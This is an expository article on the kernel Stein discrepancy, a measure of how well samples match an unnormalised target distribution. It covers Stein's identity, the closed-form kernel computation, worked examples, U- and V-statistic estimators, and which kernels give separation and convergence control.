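# Kernel Stein discrepancy: measuring samples against an unnormalised model, and where the measure fails

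## Comparing samples with a model known only up to a constant

The kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD) measures how closely a set of sample points follows a probability distribution. It requires only the gradient of the distribution's log density at those points. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use it to judge the output of random samplers and to test whether a model fits data. It belongs to the Stein discrepancies, a family of measures that dates from 2015 and adapts a technique from the early 1970s for proving limit theorems. Not every version of the KSD is a reliable guide to sample quality, as the review *Stein's Method Meets Computational Statistics* (2021) notes, and much of the later work concerns which versions are.

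### A density without its total

Let P be the target, meaning the distribution that the samples ought to follow, and let p be its density. Let Q be the distribution that the samples actually have. Suppose that a model assigns an energy E(x) to every point x, low where points are plausible and high where they are not, and that p(x) is proportional to exp(−E(x)). A density has to integrate to one, so the full formula is

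p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx.

The number Z is the normalising constant. For the one-dimensional energy E(x) = (x² − 1)², which has minima at −1 and 1, a computer can integrate exp(−E(x)) numerically on a grid and get Z ≈ 1.97 almost instantly. In 100 dimensions, the same procedure with ten grid points along each axis takes 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations. Some energies, such as a Gaussian's, have a formula for Z, but most do not.

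This problem arises routinely in Bayesian statistics, where the target is the posterior distribution. The posterior is proportional to the prior density times the likelihood of the observed data, and the constant is the integral of that product. Liu, Mackey and Oates (2026) open *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* with this example, since the prior and the likelihood are usually explicit but the integral rarely has a closed form.

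Most of the usual ways of comparing samples with a distribution need Z. The log density, for example, is −E(x) − log Z. The energy alone cannot be used to compare the likelihoods of two models, because adding 5 to every energy leaves the distribution unchanged but makes every point look less likely. One can approximate Z by simulation, but Liu, Lee and Jordan (2016), in *A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-fit Tests*, object that the errors are often large and hard to estimate. They add that for graphical models (networks of interacting variables), even approximating the likelihood is often #P-complete, which puts it among counting problems for which nobody expects a fast general algorithm. Even an exact likelihood would not show whether a sampler works. A broken sampler that returned the point x = 1 every time would achieve the highest possible average log density under the two-valley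 model.

Classical goodness-of-fit tests require the same integral. Pearson's chi-squared test sorts the sample into bins and compares each count with the model's probability for that bin. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the fraction of points below each value with the model's probability of falling below it. Both tests need to integrate p over a region to get these probabilities.

A more general approach is to choose a class of test functions and find the one whose average under Q differs most from its average under P. Probabilists call the largest gap an integral probability metric. If the class contains every function whose slope never exceeds one, this metric is the Wasserstein distance, which also equals the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn Q into P. But the average under P is unavailable. We could estimate it from points drawn from P, but the error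 of the estimated Wasserstein distance shrinks only like n^(−1/d) with n points in d dimensions, so halving it in ten dimensions takes about a thousand times as many points. The more basic problem is that a method for checking whether a sampler draws correctly from P is no help if it needs correct draws from P to begin with. Liu, Mackey and Oates call this a "chicken-and-egg problem".

### The score

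The way out starts from a quantity that does not contain Z at all. The score of P is the gradient of its log density with respect to the data point, and

s_p(x) = ∇ log p(x) = ∇(−E(x) − log Z) = −∇E(x),

because log Z is the same for every x and its gradient is zero. For the two-valley energy the score is 4x − 4x³. At x = 0.5 this equals 1.5, so the density rises to the right, towards the valley at 1. At x = 2 it equals −24, a steep pull back. For a Bayesian posterior the score is the gradient of the log prior plus the gradient of the log likelihood. For an energy computed by a neural network, standard software obtains the gradient at a small multiple of the cost of the energy itself.

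In principle, dropping the constant loses no information. If two densities are positive everywhere and have the same score everywhere, their logarithms differ by a constant. Since both densities integrate to one, that constant must be zero. In practice, though, a sample gives access to the score only at the sample points.

### Kernels and the maximum mean discrepancy

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures the similarity of two points. It must be symmetric, and for any points x₁, …, xₙ and any weights w₁, …, wₙ the double sum of wᵢ wⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) must not be negative. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2ℓ²), where the length-scale ℓ sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance. With ℓ = 1 it equals 1 for identical points, 0.607 for points at distance 1 and 0.011 at distance 3. The inverse multiquadric (IMQ) kernel, (c² + ‖x − y‖²)^β with β negative, decreases much more slowly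 with distance. With c = 1 and β = −1/2 it equals 0.32 at distance 3.

Every kernel generates a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which consists of all weighted sums f(x) = Σ wᵢ k(x, xᵢ), for any points xᵢ and weights wᵢ, and the limits of such sums. The size of f is its norm, whose square ‖f‖² is the double sum of wᵢ wⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). For example, subtracting a Gaussian bump at 1 from a Gaussian bump at 0 gives f(x) = k(x, 0) − k(x, 1), with ‖f‖² = 1 − 2 × 0.607 + 1 ≈ 0.79. The kernel thus determines which functions are in the space and how large each one is. The kernel 1 + xy + (xy)² generates only the polynomials of degree two or less, whereas the Gaussian kernel generates a far richer set of very smooth functions.

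The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the integral probability metric that results when the test functions are the members of this space with norm at most one. The search over infinitely many functions then has an exact answer:

MMD² = average of k(x, x′) − 2 × average of k(x, y) + average of k(y, y′),

where x and x′ are independent draws from Q, and y and y′ are independent draws from P. If Q puts all its mass at 0 and P puts all its mass at 1, the Gaussian kernel gives 1 − 2 × 0.607 + 1 ≈ 0.79 again. This is the squared norm of the function f above, and f, rescaled to norm one, is the test function on which the two distributions differ most.

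*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) gives a more realistic example, comparing a Gaussian distribution with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Both have mean zero and variance one, so comparing means and variances does not distinguish them. With 20,000 samples and a Gaussian kernel, the function with the largest gap was negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between. The degree-two polynomial kernel would have given an MMD of exactly zero for these two distributions. The Gaussian kernel is *characteristic*, meaning that its MMD is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

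The MMD is also easier to estimate than the Wasserstein distance, because its error shrinks like 1/√n in any dimension. But it still has the original difficulty, since two of the three averages in its formula involve P. Those averages have closed forms for a few pairings, such as a Gaussian target with a Gaussian kernel. Otherwise, estimating them requires a trustworthy sample from the target.

### When a discrepancy is large enough to matter

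A discrepancy computed from finitely many points is rarely zero, even for a flawless sampler, so a value of 0.03 means little by itself. A hypothesis test provides a threshold for judging it. The null hypothesis is that Q = P, and the test rejects it if a statistic, here an estimate of the discrepancy, exceeds the threshold. The null distribution describes how the statistic varies from sample to sample when the null hypothesis is true. Gretton and colleagues drew 50 points from each of two identical Gaussians, computed an unbiased estimate of MMD², and repeated this 2,000 times. The estimates scattered around zero, and some were negative.

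The significance level α is the probability of a false alarm that the user will accept, and it sets the threshold's position in the null distribution. At α = 0.05, the test would reject about five in every hundred perfect samplers on average. Power is the probability that the test rejects when Q differs from P. It depends on the number of points and the kind of difference. A test is consistent if its power against every fixed alternative approaches one as the sample grows.

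Consistency does not guarantee that a test will detect a difference at any given sample size, as a construction of Gretton and colleagues shows. Draw m² points from P, and let Q be the distribution that picks one of those points at random. For m = 100, Q is confined to 10,000 isolated points, so it is as different from a smooth P as a distribution can be. Yet 100 draws from Q contain no repeats about 60 percent of the time, and in those cases they are genuine draws from P, so no test can tell the difference. Failing to reject therefore does not establish that the samples follow the target.

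### Which side has a score

Whether the KSD is the right tool depends on what information is available about each of the two distributions, and we should distinguish three evaluation problems.

*Checking a sampler.* The target P is known up to its normalising constant, and the samples usually come from Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk designed so that its long-run distribution is P. Many recent variants give up that guarantee to run faster, because a larger sample with a slight bias can be more accurate than a small exact one. The standard diagnostics do not account for this bias. Effective sample size, for example, estimates how many independent draws a correlated chain is worth, but it assumes that the chain is converging to P, so a chain that settles quickly on the wrong distribution can have a large effective sample size. The KSD suits this problem because the score of P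 is available and the samples do not need to have a known density or even be random.

*Checking a trained model against data.* Here the model is the target and real observations are the samples. Nobody has a density for the process that generated the observations, but computing the KSD requires only the model's score, which an energy model provides, and not that density. Liu, Lee and Jordan work in this setting. The calculation is the same as for checking a sampler, but a mismatch now counts against the model rather than the samples, because the target is no longer correct by definition.

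Some image generators pass random noise through a network and provide no density, normalised or not. The photographs they imitate don't come with a density either. Comparing the two means testing whether two samples have the same distribution, which is what the MMD was built for. Gretton and colleagues mention biologists who want to know whether measurements of the same tissue from two laboratories can be analysed together. The KSD does not apply directly, because neither sample comes with a score. One could first estimate a score from one of the samples, but every error in the estimate would then affect the discrepancy.

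When a model has both an energy and a sampler, the model may fit the data badly, or the sampler may not draw accurately from the model. Telling these problems apart requires separate comparisons.

### From a limit theorem to a quality measure

The KSD's technique comes from work on the central limit theorem, which states that sums of many random quantities tend towards the normal distribution. According to *Stein’s method of normal approximation* (2021), the statistician Charles Stein began developing the technique in the 1960s. *Stein’s (magic) method* (2014) recounts that he disliked the existing proofs of one version of the theorem, so he devised one without Fourier analysis for his class at Stanford. He published the method in *A bound for the error in the normal approximation to the distribution* (1972), which treated sums of dependent variables and gave explicit limits on the error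 at a finite sample size. His main tool was a family of expressions whose average is zero under the normal distribution, so that a nonzero average under another distribution measures its distance from normal. Around 1990 the probabilists Andrew Barbour and Friedrich Götze found a general way to construct such expressions for other distributions, from a random process that leaves the distribution unchanged.

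For four decades Stein's method remained mainly a tool for proofs. In *Measuring Sample Quality with Stein's Method*, Gorham and Mackey (2015) used it to build a measure that a computer can evaluate on a given sample. They wanted the measure to go to zero when samples converge to the target, stay away from zero when they do not, and be feasible to compute. They allowed only test functions whose average under P is zero by construction. This removes the expectation under P from the integral probability metric, so the measure depends only on the sample and the score. They proved that for a large class of single-peaked targets (strongly log-concave ones with well-behaved derivatives), the measure tends to zero only if the Wasserstein distance does.

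The first demonstration used a standard normal target. For draws from the target, the discrepancy fell as n^(−0.52), close to the 1/√n expected of random sampling. For draws from a Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, rescaled to have the same variance, the discrepancy levelled off above zero. An earlier diagnostic based on the average score could not have separated the two, because it depends only on the mean and variance when the target is normal.

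Finding the worst test function required solving a linear program for each coordinate of the space, which took between about 1 and 12 seconds per coordinate for 1,000 sample points in the reported experiments. A year later, Liu, Lee and Jordan and, independently, a second group removed the need for this optimisation by drawing the test functions from the space generated by a kernel, where the maximum has a closed formula, as it does for the MMD.

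## How the kernel Stein discrepancy is computed

The derivation of the 2016 closed formula has two steps. First, integration by parts gives a large set of functions whose average under the target is zero. Then the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality identifies the function in this set whose average over the sample is furthest from zero, so no search is needed.

### Stein's identity

Let P be a target on the real line with a smooth, positive density p, and let g be any differentiable function. By the product rule, (gp)′ = g′p + gp′. The score is the derivative of log p, which equals p′/p, so p′ = s_p p and

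(gp)′ = (g′ + g s_p) p.

Now integrate both sides over the whole line. The right side becomes the average of g′ + g s_p under P. The left side becomes the limit of g(x)p(x) at +∞ minus its limit at −∞. If g(x)p(x) tends to zero in both directions, then

E_P[g′(X) + g(X) s_p(X)] = 0,

where E_P stands for the average over draws X from P. This is Stein's identity. For the standard normal distribution N(0,1), whose score is −x, it reads E_P[g′(X)] = E_P[X g(X)]. Choosing g(x) = x gives the variance, 1, and g(x) = x³ gives the fourth moment, 3.

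The identity can fail when the boundary condition is not met. For example, the exponential distribution has density e^(−x) for x ≥ 0 and a score of −1 everywhere. With the constant function g = 1, the expression g′ + g s_p equals −1 at every point, so its average is −1 instead of 0. The identity fails because g(x)p(x) equals 1 at x = 0, where the integral starts. Only functions with g(0) = 0 satisfy the identity. For targets on a bounded region, Liu, Mackey and Oates recommend a kernel that vanishes on the boundary, which makes every test function vanish there too.

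When the points come from another distribution Q, the average is usually not zero. For example, if the target is N(0,1), g(x) = x, and the points come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the average is 1 − 4 = −3. Liu, Lee and Jordan start from the converse result that Q and P have the same density if the average under Q is zero for every smooth g that meets the boundary condition. A nonzero average is therefore evidence that Q differs from P, and the next step is to choose g.

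### The Langevin operator

In d dimensions, g assigns a vector to every point, like a wind map. The Langevin operator turns this vector field into an ordinary function:

(T_P g)(x) = ∇·g(x) + g(x)·s_p(x).

The divergence ∇·g is the sum of the derivatives ∂gᵢ/∂xᵢ and measures how much the arrows spread out from x. The product g·s_p is positive where the arrows point towards higher density. Their sum, T_P g, equals ∇·(pg)/p, the net outflow from x per unit of probability if the mass of P moved with velocity g. Mass that leaves one place arrives at another, so the average of T_P g under P is zero, provided no mass escapes to infinity.

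Gorham and Mackey derived the operator in 2015 from the Langevin diffusion, a random process in which a particle drifts along half the score while Brownian noise moves it. If u is a smooth function and the particle starts at x, the average of u(particle) initially changes at the rate ½(∇u·s_p + ∇·∇u), which is T_P g for g = ½∇u. The diffusion leaves P unchanged, so this rate averages to zero when x is drawn from P. For a sample from Q, the average of T_P g is the initial rate at which the average of u would change if the diffusion started from the sample points.

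Many other operators produce functions with mean zero under P. Liu, Mackey and Oates mention two extremes. One maps every g to zero and so contains no information about P. The other maps g to g − E_P[g], which would be ideal if E_P[g] could be computed. The Langevin operator depends on P only through the score, but it takes derivatives with respect to x, so discrete data require a different operator.

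### Limiting the test function

Doubling g doubles the average of T_P g, so the largest average is infinite unless something limits the size of g. Gorham and Mackey originally required that g, its gradient, and the rate of change of its gradient nowhere exceed one, which imposes infinitely many constraints. Their graph Stein discrepancy enforces such constraints only at the sample points and between pairs of points joined by an edge in a graph.

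The objective is linear in the values and derivatives of g at the n sample points and depends on nothing else about g. When distances are sums of absolute coordinate differences, the coordinates separate, so each has its own linear program. The program for coordinate j has n unknown values of g_j and nd unknown derivatives, all at most one in absolute value. Between two points joined by an edge, the values and the derivatives may differ by no more than the distance between the points. The value at each point must also be within half the squared distance of the linear prediction made from the value and derivatives at the other. For 1,000 points in ten dimensions, there are ten programs with 11,000 unknowns each.

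Joining every pair of points would produce about half a million edges. Gorham and Mackey instead used a sparse graph, called a 2-spanner, in which the shortest path between any two points is at most twice the distance between them. The number of edges grows in proportion to n, and the discrepancy increases by a factor of at most eight.

### The closed form

Now let each component of g belong to the space generated by a base kernel k, and require ‖g₁‖² + … + ‖g_d‖² ≤ 1. The advantage of this limit is that the space has an inner product. If f = Σ wᵢ k(·, xᵢ) and h = Σ vⱼ k(·, yⱼ), then ⟨f, h⟩ is the double sum of wᵢ vⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ), and ‖f‖² = ⟨f, f⟩. Taking h = k(·, x) gives

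⟨f, k(·, x)⟩ = Σ wᵢ k(xᵢ, x) = f(x),

so evaluating f at a point is the same as taking an inner product. Differentiating both sides with respect to x turns the slope of f at x into an inner product as well. In one dimension, it follows that

(T_P g)(x) = ⟨g, ξ_x⟩, where ξ_x = s_p(x) k(x, ·) + ∂ₓk(x, ·).

Averaging over Q gives E_Q[T_P g] = ⟨g, ξ_Q⟩, where ξ_Q is the average of the functions ξ_x. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the inner product of ξ_Q with a function of norm at most one cannot exceed ‖ξ_Q‖, and it reaches that value at g\* = ξ_Q/‖ξ_Q‖. The worst case is therefore ‖ξ_Q‖. The squared norm of an average is a double average of inner products, so

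KSD² = E[k_p(x, x′)], with x and x′ independent draws from Q, and k_p(x, x′) = ⟨ξ_x, ξ_x′⟩.

The same argument works in d dimensions, one component at a time. For n sample points it gives

KSD = √( (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k_p(xᵢ, xⱼ) ).

Chwialkowski, Strathmann and Gretton (2016) derived the formula this way in *A Kernel Test of Goodness of Fit*, independently of Liu, Lee and Jordan. Oates and colleagues had already used the function k_p, now known as the Stein kernel, to reduce the variance of Monte Carlo estimates of integrals. Liu, Lee and Jordan write p for the distribution of the samples and q for the target, and their KSD is the square of the one here.

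The computation needs the score at each of the n points and the Stein kernel for each pair of points, and separate processors can evaluate the pairs in parallel. Gorham and Mackey (2017), in *Measuring Sample Quality with Kernels*, timed it against the graph Stein discrepancy, giving each method d processor cores in d dimensions. The two took almost the same time when d = 1, but when d = 4 the kernel version was 10 to 1,000 times faster.

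### The four terms of the Stein kernel

Written out, the inner product is

k_p(x, y) = s_p(x)·s_p(y) k(x, y) + s_p(x)·∇_y k(x, y) + s_p(y)·∇ₓk(x, y) + ∇ₓ·∇_y k(x, y).

The product s_p(x)·s_p(y) k(x, y) compares the directions in which the density rises at the two points. If a sample lies entirely on one side of a peak, all its scores point the same way, so the products are positive and add up. Two points on opposite sides of the peak have opposing scores, so their product is negative. The factor k(x, y) gives nearby pairs more weight.

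The two mixed terms, s_p(x)·∇_y k(x, y) and s_p(y)·∇ₓk(x, y), compare the score at each point with the direction to the other point. For a kernel that decreases with distance, ∇_y k(x, y) points from y towards x. Its dot product with s_p(x) is positive when the density at x rises away from y and negative when it rises towards y. These terms increase the discrepancy for pairs that ought to be further apart and reduce it for pairs that ought to be closer together.

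The term ∇ₓ·∇_y k(x, y), the sum of the mixed derivatives ∂²k/∂xᵢ∂yᵢ, does not involve the target. For the IMQ kernel (1 + r²)^(−1/2) in one dimension, with r = x − y, it equals (1 − 2r²)/(1 + r²)^(5/2). This is 1 when the points coincide, zero at a distance of about 0.71, and slightly negative beyond that, so the term penalises samples that clump together.

### Three samples of two points

With the target N(0,1) and this IMQ kernel, the four terms combine into

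k_p(x, y) = xy/(1 + r²)^(1/2) − r²/(1 + r²)^(3/2) + (1 − 2r²)/(1 + r²)^(5/2),

and at a single point k_p(x, x) = x² + 1. This is enough to score the samples {−1, 1}, {0, 0} and {1, 3} by hand.

| Pair (x, y) | Product of scores | Mixed terms | Kernel term | k_p(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) or (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | −0.447 | −0.358 | −0.125 | −0.930 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
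| (3, 3) | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| (1, 3) | 1.342 | −0.358 | −0.125 | 0.859 |

A sample of two points has four ordered pairs, counting each point with itself. For {−1, 1} the squared KSD is (2 + 2 − 0.930 − 0.930)/4 = 0.535, so the KSD is 0.73. For {0, 0} all four pairs give a value of 1, so the KSD is 1.00. For {1, 3} the squared KSD is (2 + 10 + 0.859 + 0.859)/4 = 3.43, so the KSD is 1.85.

The sample {0, 0} has the highest likelihood of the three, but it has no spread, and its whole discrepancy comes from the term that penalises clumping. The sample {−1, 1} has a lower discrepancy because its two scores cancel. Most of the discrepancy of {1, 3} comes from the entry for the point 3, where the score is −3.

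None of these values is close to zero, and no pair of points could give a KSD that is. Among pairs {−a, a}, the smallest KSD is about 0.52, at a ≈ 0.54.

### Where the sample has too many points

The derivation also yields the test function that attains the maximum:

h(y) = (T_P g\*)(y) = (1/KSD) × average over the sample of k_p(xᵢ, y).

This witness function has average zero under P, and its average over the sample is the KSD. It is positive where the sample has too many points relative to the target and negative where it has too few, after the kernel smooths the difference.

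For the sample {0, 0} the witness function is (1 − 3y² − y⁴)/(1 + y²)^(5/2). It equals 1 at y = 0, crosses zero at about ±0.55, and is about −0.53 at ±1. The sample has too much mass near the centre, where the function is positive, and too little everywhere else, where it is negative. The underlying field g\*(y) = y/(1 + y²)^(3/2) points away from zero on both sides, the direction the two points would have to move.

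Gorham and Mackey gave a larger example in 2017. Their target was an equal mixture of two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred at −1.5 and 1.5. They computed the witness function for 1,000 points drawn from the left component only. It had large positive values on the left, and the negative values near the missing component did not offset them. The KSD of this sample stayed away from zero as they added points, but for draws from the full mixture it fell as n^(−0.51). The two components overlap heavily, so some of the points drawn from the left component fell between the two centres, where the score reflects both components.

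### The difference between two scores

If Q has a smooth density of its own, with score s_q, the squared KSD has a second form. Stein's identity applied to Q gives E_Q[∇·g + g·s_q] = 0. Subtracting this from the average of T_P g cancels the divergence and leaves

E_Q[T_P g] = E_Q[g·(s_p − s_q)].

Applying the same step to both arguments of the kernel gives

KSD² = E[(s_p(x) − s_q(x))·(s_p(x′) − s_q(x′)) k(x, x′)], with x and x′ independent draws from Q.

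Liu, Lee and Jordan take this as the definition. It cannot be computed from a sample, because s_q is unknown, but it shows what the KSD measures. If Q is N(μ, 1) and P is N(0, 1), the score difference is −μ at every point. The squared KSD is μ² times the average kernel value for two independent draws from Q, which is about 0.71 with the IMQ kernel above. A shift of half a standard deviation gives a KSD of 0.42.

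The Fisher divergence is the average of ‖s_p(x) − s_q(x)‖² under Q, which is μ² in the same example. Its square root is the largest value of E_Q[g·(s_p − s_q)] when g ranges over all fields whose average squared length under Q is at most one, instead of over the unit ball of a kernel space as in the KSD. The best g is proportional to the score difference. The kernel ball contains only smoother functions, so the KSD is the weaker measure. Liu, Lee and Jordan prove that KSD² is at most the Fisher divergence times the root mean square of k(x, x′), so a small Fisher divergence guarantees a small KSD if the kernel never exceeds one.

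A small KSD does not in general imply a small Fisher divergence. If the score difference oscillates rapidly, neighbouring points have differences of opposite sign, and the products of these differences largely cancel in the KSD. The Fisher divergence squares the difference at each point, so these differences do not cancel.

The Fisher divergence is harder to use as a measure of sample quality. Expanding the square leaves a term that depends only on s_q, and estimating it requires estimating the unknown density. When fitting a model, one can drop this term because it is the same for every candidate model. This gives score matching, which Aapo Hyvärinen published in 2005. The remaining terms still contain second derivatives of log p, which Liu, Mackey and Oates describe as almost always prohibitive for models built on systems of physical equations. A finite set of points also has no density,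 so its Fisher divergence from P is undefined, whereas its KSD is a finite number.

### An MMD with a kernel made for the target

The KSD is also a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), with k_p as the kernel. For any fixed x, the function k_p(x, ·) is the Langevin operator applied to a function from the base kernel's space, so its average under P is zero. The two averages in the MMD formula that involve P are then zero, which leaves the average of k_p(x, x′) over pairs of sample points. According to Gorham and Mackey's 2017 paper, this holds if the base kernel and its first and mixed derivatives are continuous and bounded and the average length of the score under P is finite.

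The KSD is not symmetric, because the target determines the kernel and so exchanging P and Q changes the kernel. This dependence on the target also often makes k_p unbounded even when k is bounded. In the normal example, k_p(x, x) = x² + 1, so a single distant point can dominate the sum.

### Two estimators

If the sample points are independent draws from Q, there are two standard ways to estimate the squared KSD of Q. The V-statistic averages over all n² ordered pairs, including each point with itself:

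V = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k_p(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The U-statistic leaves out the pairs of a point with itself:

U = (1/(n(n − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} k_p(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The V-statistic is the exact squared KSD of the n points as a set. It is never negative, because k_p is itself a kernel. As an estimate for Q, however, it is too high on average. When Q = P, every term with i ≠ j has mean zero, and only the n diagonal terms contribute, so

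mean of V = E_P[k_p(X, X)]/n.

In the normal example E_P[X² + 1] = 2, so the squared KSD of n perfect draws has mean 2/n. For 100 draws this is 0.02, which corresponds to a KSD of about 0.14. For two draws it is 1, which is also the squared KSD of {0, 0}. That sample is obviously poor, yet it scores no worse than two perfect draws do on average, because two points give very little information.

The U-statistic is unbiased, so its mean is the squared KSD of Q. When Q = P, that mean is zero, so the statistic is sometimes negative, and a negative value has no square root to report as a KSD. Gao and Arias-Castro (2026), in *Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Stein Sampling in R*, computed both statistics for the same 400 draws from a two-dimensional standard normal distribution, which was also the target. With a Gaussian kernel, nU was −1.28 and nV was 2.69. The gap of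 about 4 is the average of k_p(xᵢ, xᵢ), which equals ‖xᵢ‖² + 2 for this target and kernel and has mean 4. Tests based on the two statistics, each with its own null distribution, gave almost identical p-values, 0.803 and 0.802.

The two statistics can rank small samples differently. The U-statistics of the three samples above are −0.93 for {−1, 1}, 1.00 for {0, 0} and 0.86 for {1, 3}. The U-statistic ranks {1, 3} ahead of {0, 0} because it omits the diagonal, which contains the entry of 10 for the point 3. The V-statistic is the safer choice for comparing particular sets of points, especially if an algorithm placed them deliberately, since the U-statistic is unbiased only for independent draws. The U-statistic is better suited to estimating how far Q is from P when the points are independent draws from Q.

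### When zero means equality

A discrepancy separates P from other distributions if it is zero only when Q = P. Whether the KSD does so depends on the base kernel. Consider k(x, y) = 1 + xy with the N(0,1) target. Its space contains only straight lines, and the Stein kernel simplifies to

k_p(x, y) = xy + (x² − 1)(y² − 1).

The squared KSD of a sample is then the square of its mean plus the square of the difference between its average x² and 1. The sample {−1, 1} has mean 0 and average x² equal to 1, so its KSD is exactly zero, although two points are nothing like a normal distribution. Liu, Lee and Jordan show more generally that, for any base kernel, the squared KSD is a weighted sum of squared violations of Stein's identity, one for each eigenfunction (basic function) of the kernel. A mismatch that does not violate the identity for any of these functions adds nothing to the KSD.

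Richer kernels close this gap. Chwialkowski and colleagues proved separation under three conditions:

- The kernel is C₀-universal, meaning that its functions can approximate every continuous function that vanishes at infinity. The Gaussian kernel qualifies.
- The average of k_q(x, x) under Q is finite, where k_q is the Stein kernel built from the score of Q.
- The Fisher divergence between Q and P is finite.

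The proof uses the score-difference form of the KSD. If the KSD is zero, then ξ_Q = 0, so the average of (s_p(x) − s_q(x)) k(x, ·) under Q is the zero function. If the kernel is C₀-universal, this implies s_p = s_q, and two densities with the same score are equal.

Liu, Lee and Jordan reached the same conclusion for kernels that are strictly positive definite in an integral sense, provided that the score difference multiplied by the density of Q is square-integrable. This condition holds in one dimension for samples from a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, and a Gaussian target, although they gave this pair as a case where it fails. The Cauchy density falls like 1/x² and the score difference grows like x, so their product falls like 1/x, and the square of that has a finite integral in the tails. Liu, Mackey and Oates accordingly include this pair among those that the square-integrability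 argument covers. The pair does violate a condition of a different theorem, which requires the score of P to have a finite average length under Q.

Both 2016 proofs assume that Q has a density, which excludes every finite sample. A 2024 theorem by Barp and colleagues removes this restriction. The base kernel must be smooth and depend only on x − y, and on each bounded region its Fourier transform must stay above some positive number. The Gaussian and IMQ kernels both satisfy this. Stein's identity must hold for the functions of the kernel, and the score of P may grow no faster than exp(c Σ √|xᵢ|) for some constant c, which allows any polynomial growth. Under these conditions, for any distribution Q, the KSD is zero only if Q = P.

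So no finite sample can have a KSD of exactly zero against such a target. Measured values are positive in practice, and separation does not guarantee that a sample with a small KSD is close to the target. That guarantee requires convergence control, a stronger property that the Gaussian kernel lacks in three or more dimensions even though it separates.

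## Which kernels make a small value trustworthy

Separation covers only a KSD of exactly zero, which users do not see in practice. They are more likely to see the KSD fall along a sequence of growing samples Q₁, Q₂, …, and it can tend to zero even if the samples get no closer to the target.

Liu and colleagues' 2026 monograph therefore lists two further properties. Convergence detection means the discrepancy tends to zero whenever Qₙ converges to P. Convergence control means Qₙ converges to P whenever the discrepancy tends to zero. Convergence here usually means weak convergence, in which the average of every bounded continuous function under Qₙ approaches its average under P.

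Detection is easier to establish than control. Gorham and Mackey proved in 2017 that the KSD tends to zero whenever the Wasserstein distance does, provided that the base kernel has bounded second derivatives in each argument and the score is Lipschitz (it changes at most in proportion to the distance moved) with a finite mean square under P. The Gaussian and IMQ kernels both satisfy the kernel condition. Control depends on how quickly the kernel decays.

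### A sample that spreads out forever

Let D(r) be the largest magnitude of the kernel, its gradient or the term ∇ₓ·∇_y k over all pairs of points at least r apart. Gorham and Mackey proved that if the target is N(0, I) in d ≥ 3 dimensions and D(r) falls faster than r^(−2d/(d−2)), the KSD can approach zero even when the samples do not converge to the target. The exponent is −6 in three dimensions and −4 in four, and it approaches −2 as d grows, so the result rules out more kernels in higher dimensions.

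In three or more dimensions, the theorem rules out the Gaussian kernel, the Matérn kernels, which decay exponentially, and Wendland's compactly supported kernels, which are zero beyond a fixed distance. The IMQ kernel decays like r^(2β), and the theorem rules it out when β < −1 and d > 2β/(β + 1). It is therefore ruled out above four dimensions for β = −2 and above six for β = −3/2.

The counterexample places n points in a ball of radius R = 2n^(1/d) log n, with any two at least 2 log n apart. They fit because the radius is n^(1/d) times the spacing. The squared KSD is the average of k_p over all n² ordered pairs. For the Gaussian kernel with length-scale 1, pairs of a point with itself and pairs of distinct points behave as follows.

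- *Pairs of different points.* The score is −x, so |k_p(x, y)| is at most (R + 1)² D(2 log n). The Gaussian kernel at distance 2 log n equals exp(−2 log² n), which shrinks faster than any power of n. This easily outweighs the growth of R², so these terms vanish.
- *Pairs of a point with itself.* Here k_p(x, x) = ‖x‖² + d, which is at most R² + d. There are only n such pairs among n², so they contribute at most (R² + d)/n.

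The squared KSD is therefore at most of order

R²/n = 4 n^(2/d − 1) log² n.

The exponent 2/d − 1 is positive in one dimension, zero in two and negative from three upwards, so this bound tends to zero only if d ≥ 3. A distant point has a large score, which raises the KSD. But when d ≥ 3, n points can stay far apart without going very far out, and dividing by n more than offsets their larger scores.

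Meanwhile the sample abandons the target. Two points within r of the origin are at most 2r apart, so once log n exceeds r, at most one of the n points can lie that close. The fraction of the sample in any fixed region tends to zero, and the sequence converges to no distribution at all. This table gives the upper bound on the KSD itself, √((R² + d)/n), for the Gaussian kernel:

| Dimension | n = 10³ | n = 10⁶ | n = 10⁹ |
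|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.8 | 27.6 | 41.4 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 0.44 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.010 |

In three dimensions the bound is still above 1 for a billion points, so the failure there is mainly theoretical. In ten dimensions, a million points scattered through a ball of radius 110 have a KSD of at most 0.11, although at most one of them lies within 13 units of the origin and nearly all of the target's mass lies within 6. About 1,650 perfect draws from the target would give the same value, and a million would give about 0.004. Comparing the KSD with that of a million perfect draws would therefore reveal the problem with this particular sample, but the KSD alone would not.

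Gorham and Mackey tested this construction numerically. They drew candidate points uniformly from the ball, kept each one that was at least 2 log n from those already kept, and stopped at n points. The KSDs with a Gaussian kernel and a Matérn kernel fell towards zero, faster in higher dimensions. The KSD with the IMQ kernel (c = 1, β = −1/2) stayed away from zero on the same kind of sample. An ordinary sampler is unlikely to produce points spread out like this, but an algorithm that places points to make the KSD small could exploit this weakness of the Gaussian and Matérn kernels.

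The same paper proves that, in one dimension, the Gaussian, Matérn and IMQ kernels all control convergence for a large class of targets. Neither theorem covers two dimensions.

### Tightness

A sequence of distributions Qₙ is tight if no mass escapes to infinity, meaning that for every ε > 0 some radius contains all but a fraction ε of Qₙ for every large n. The sequence above is not tight. Gorham and Mackey proved that if a sequence is tight and its KSD tends to zero, it converges to P, even with a Gaussian kernel. Their proof covers the same class of targets as the one-dimensional result.

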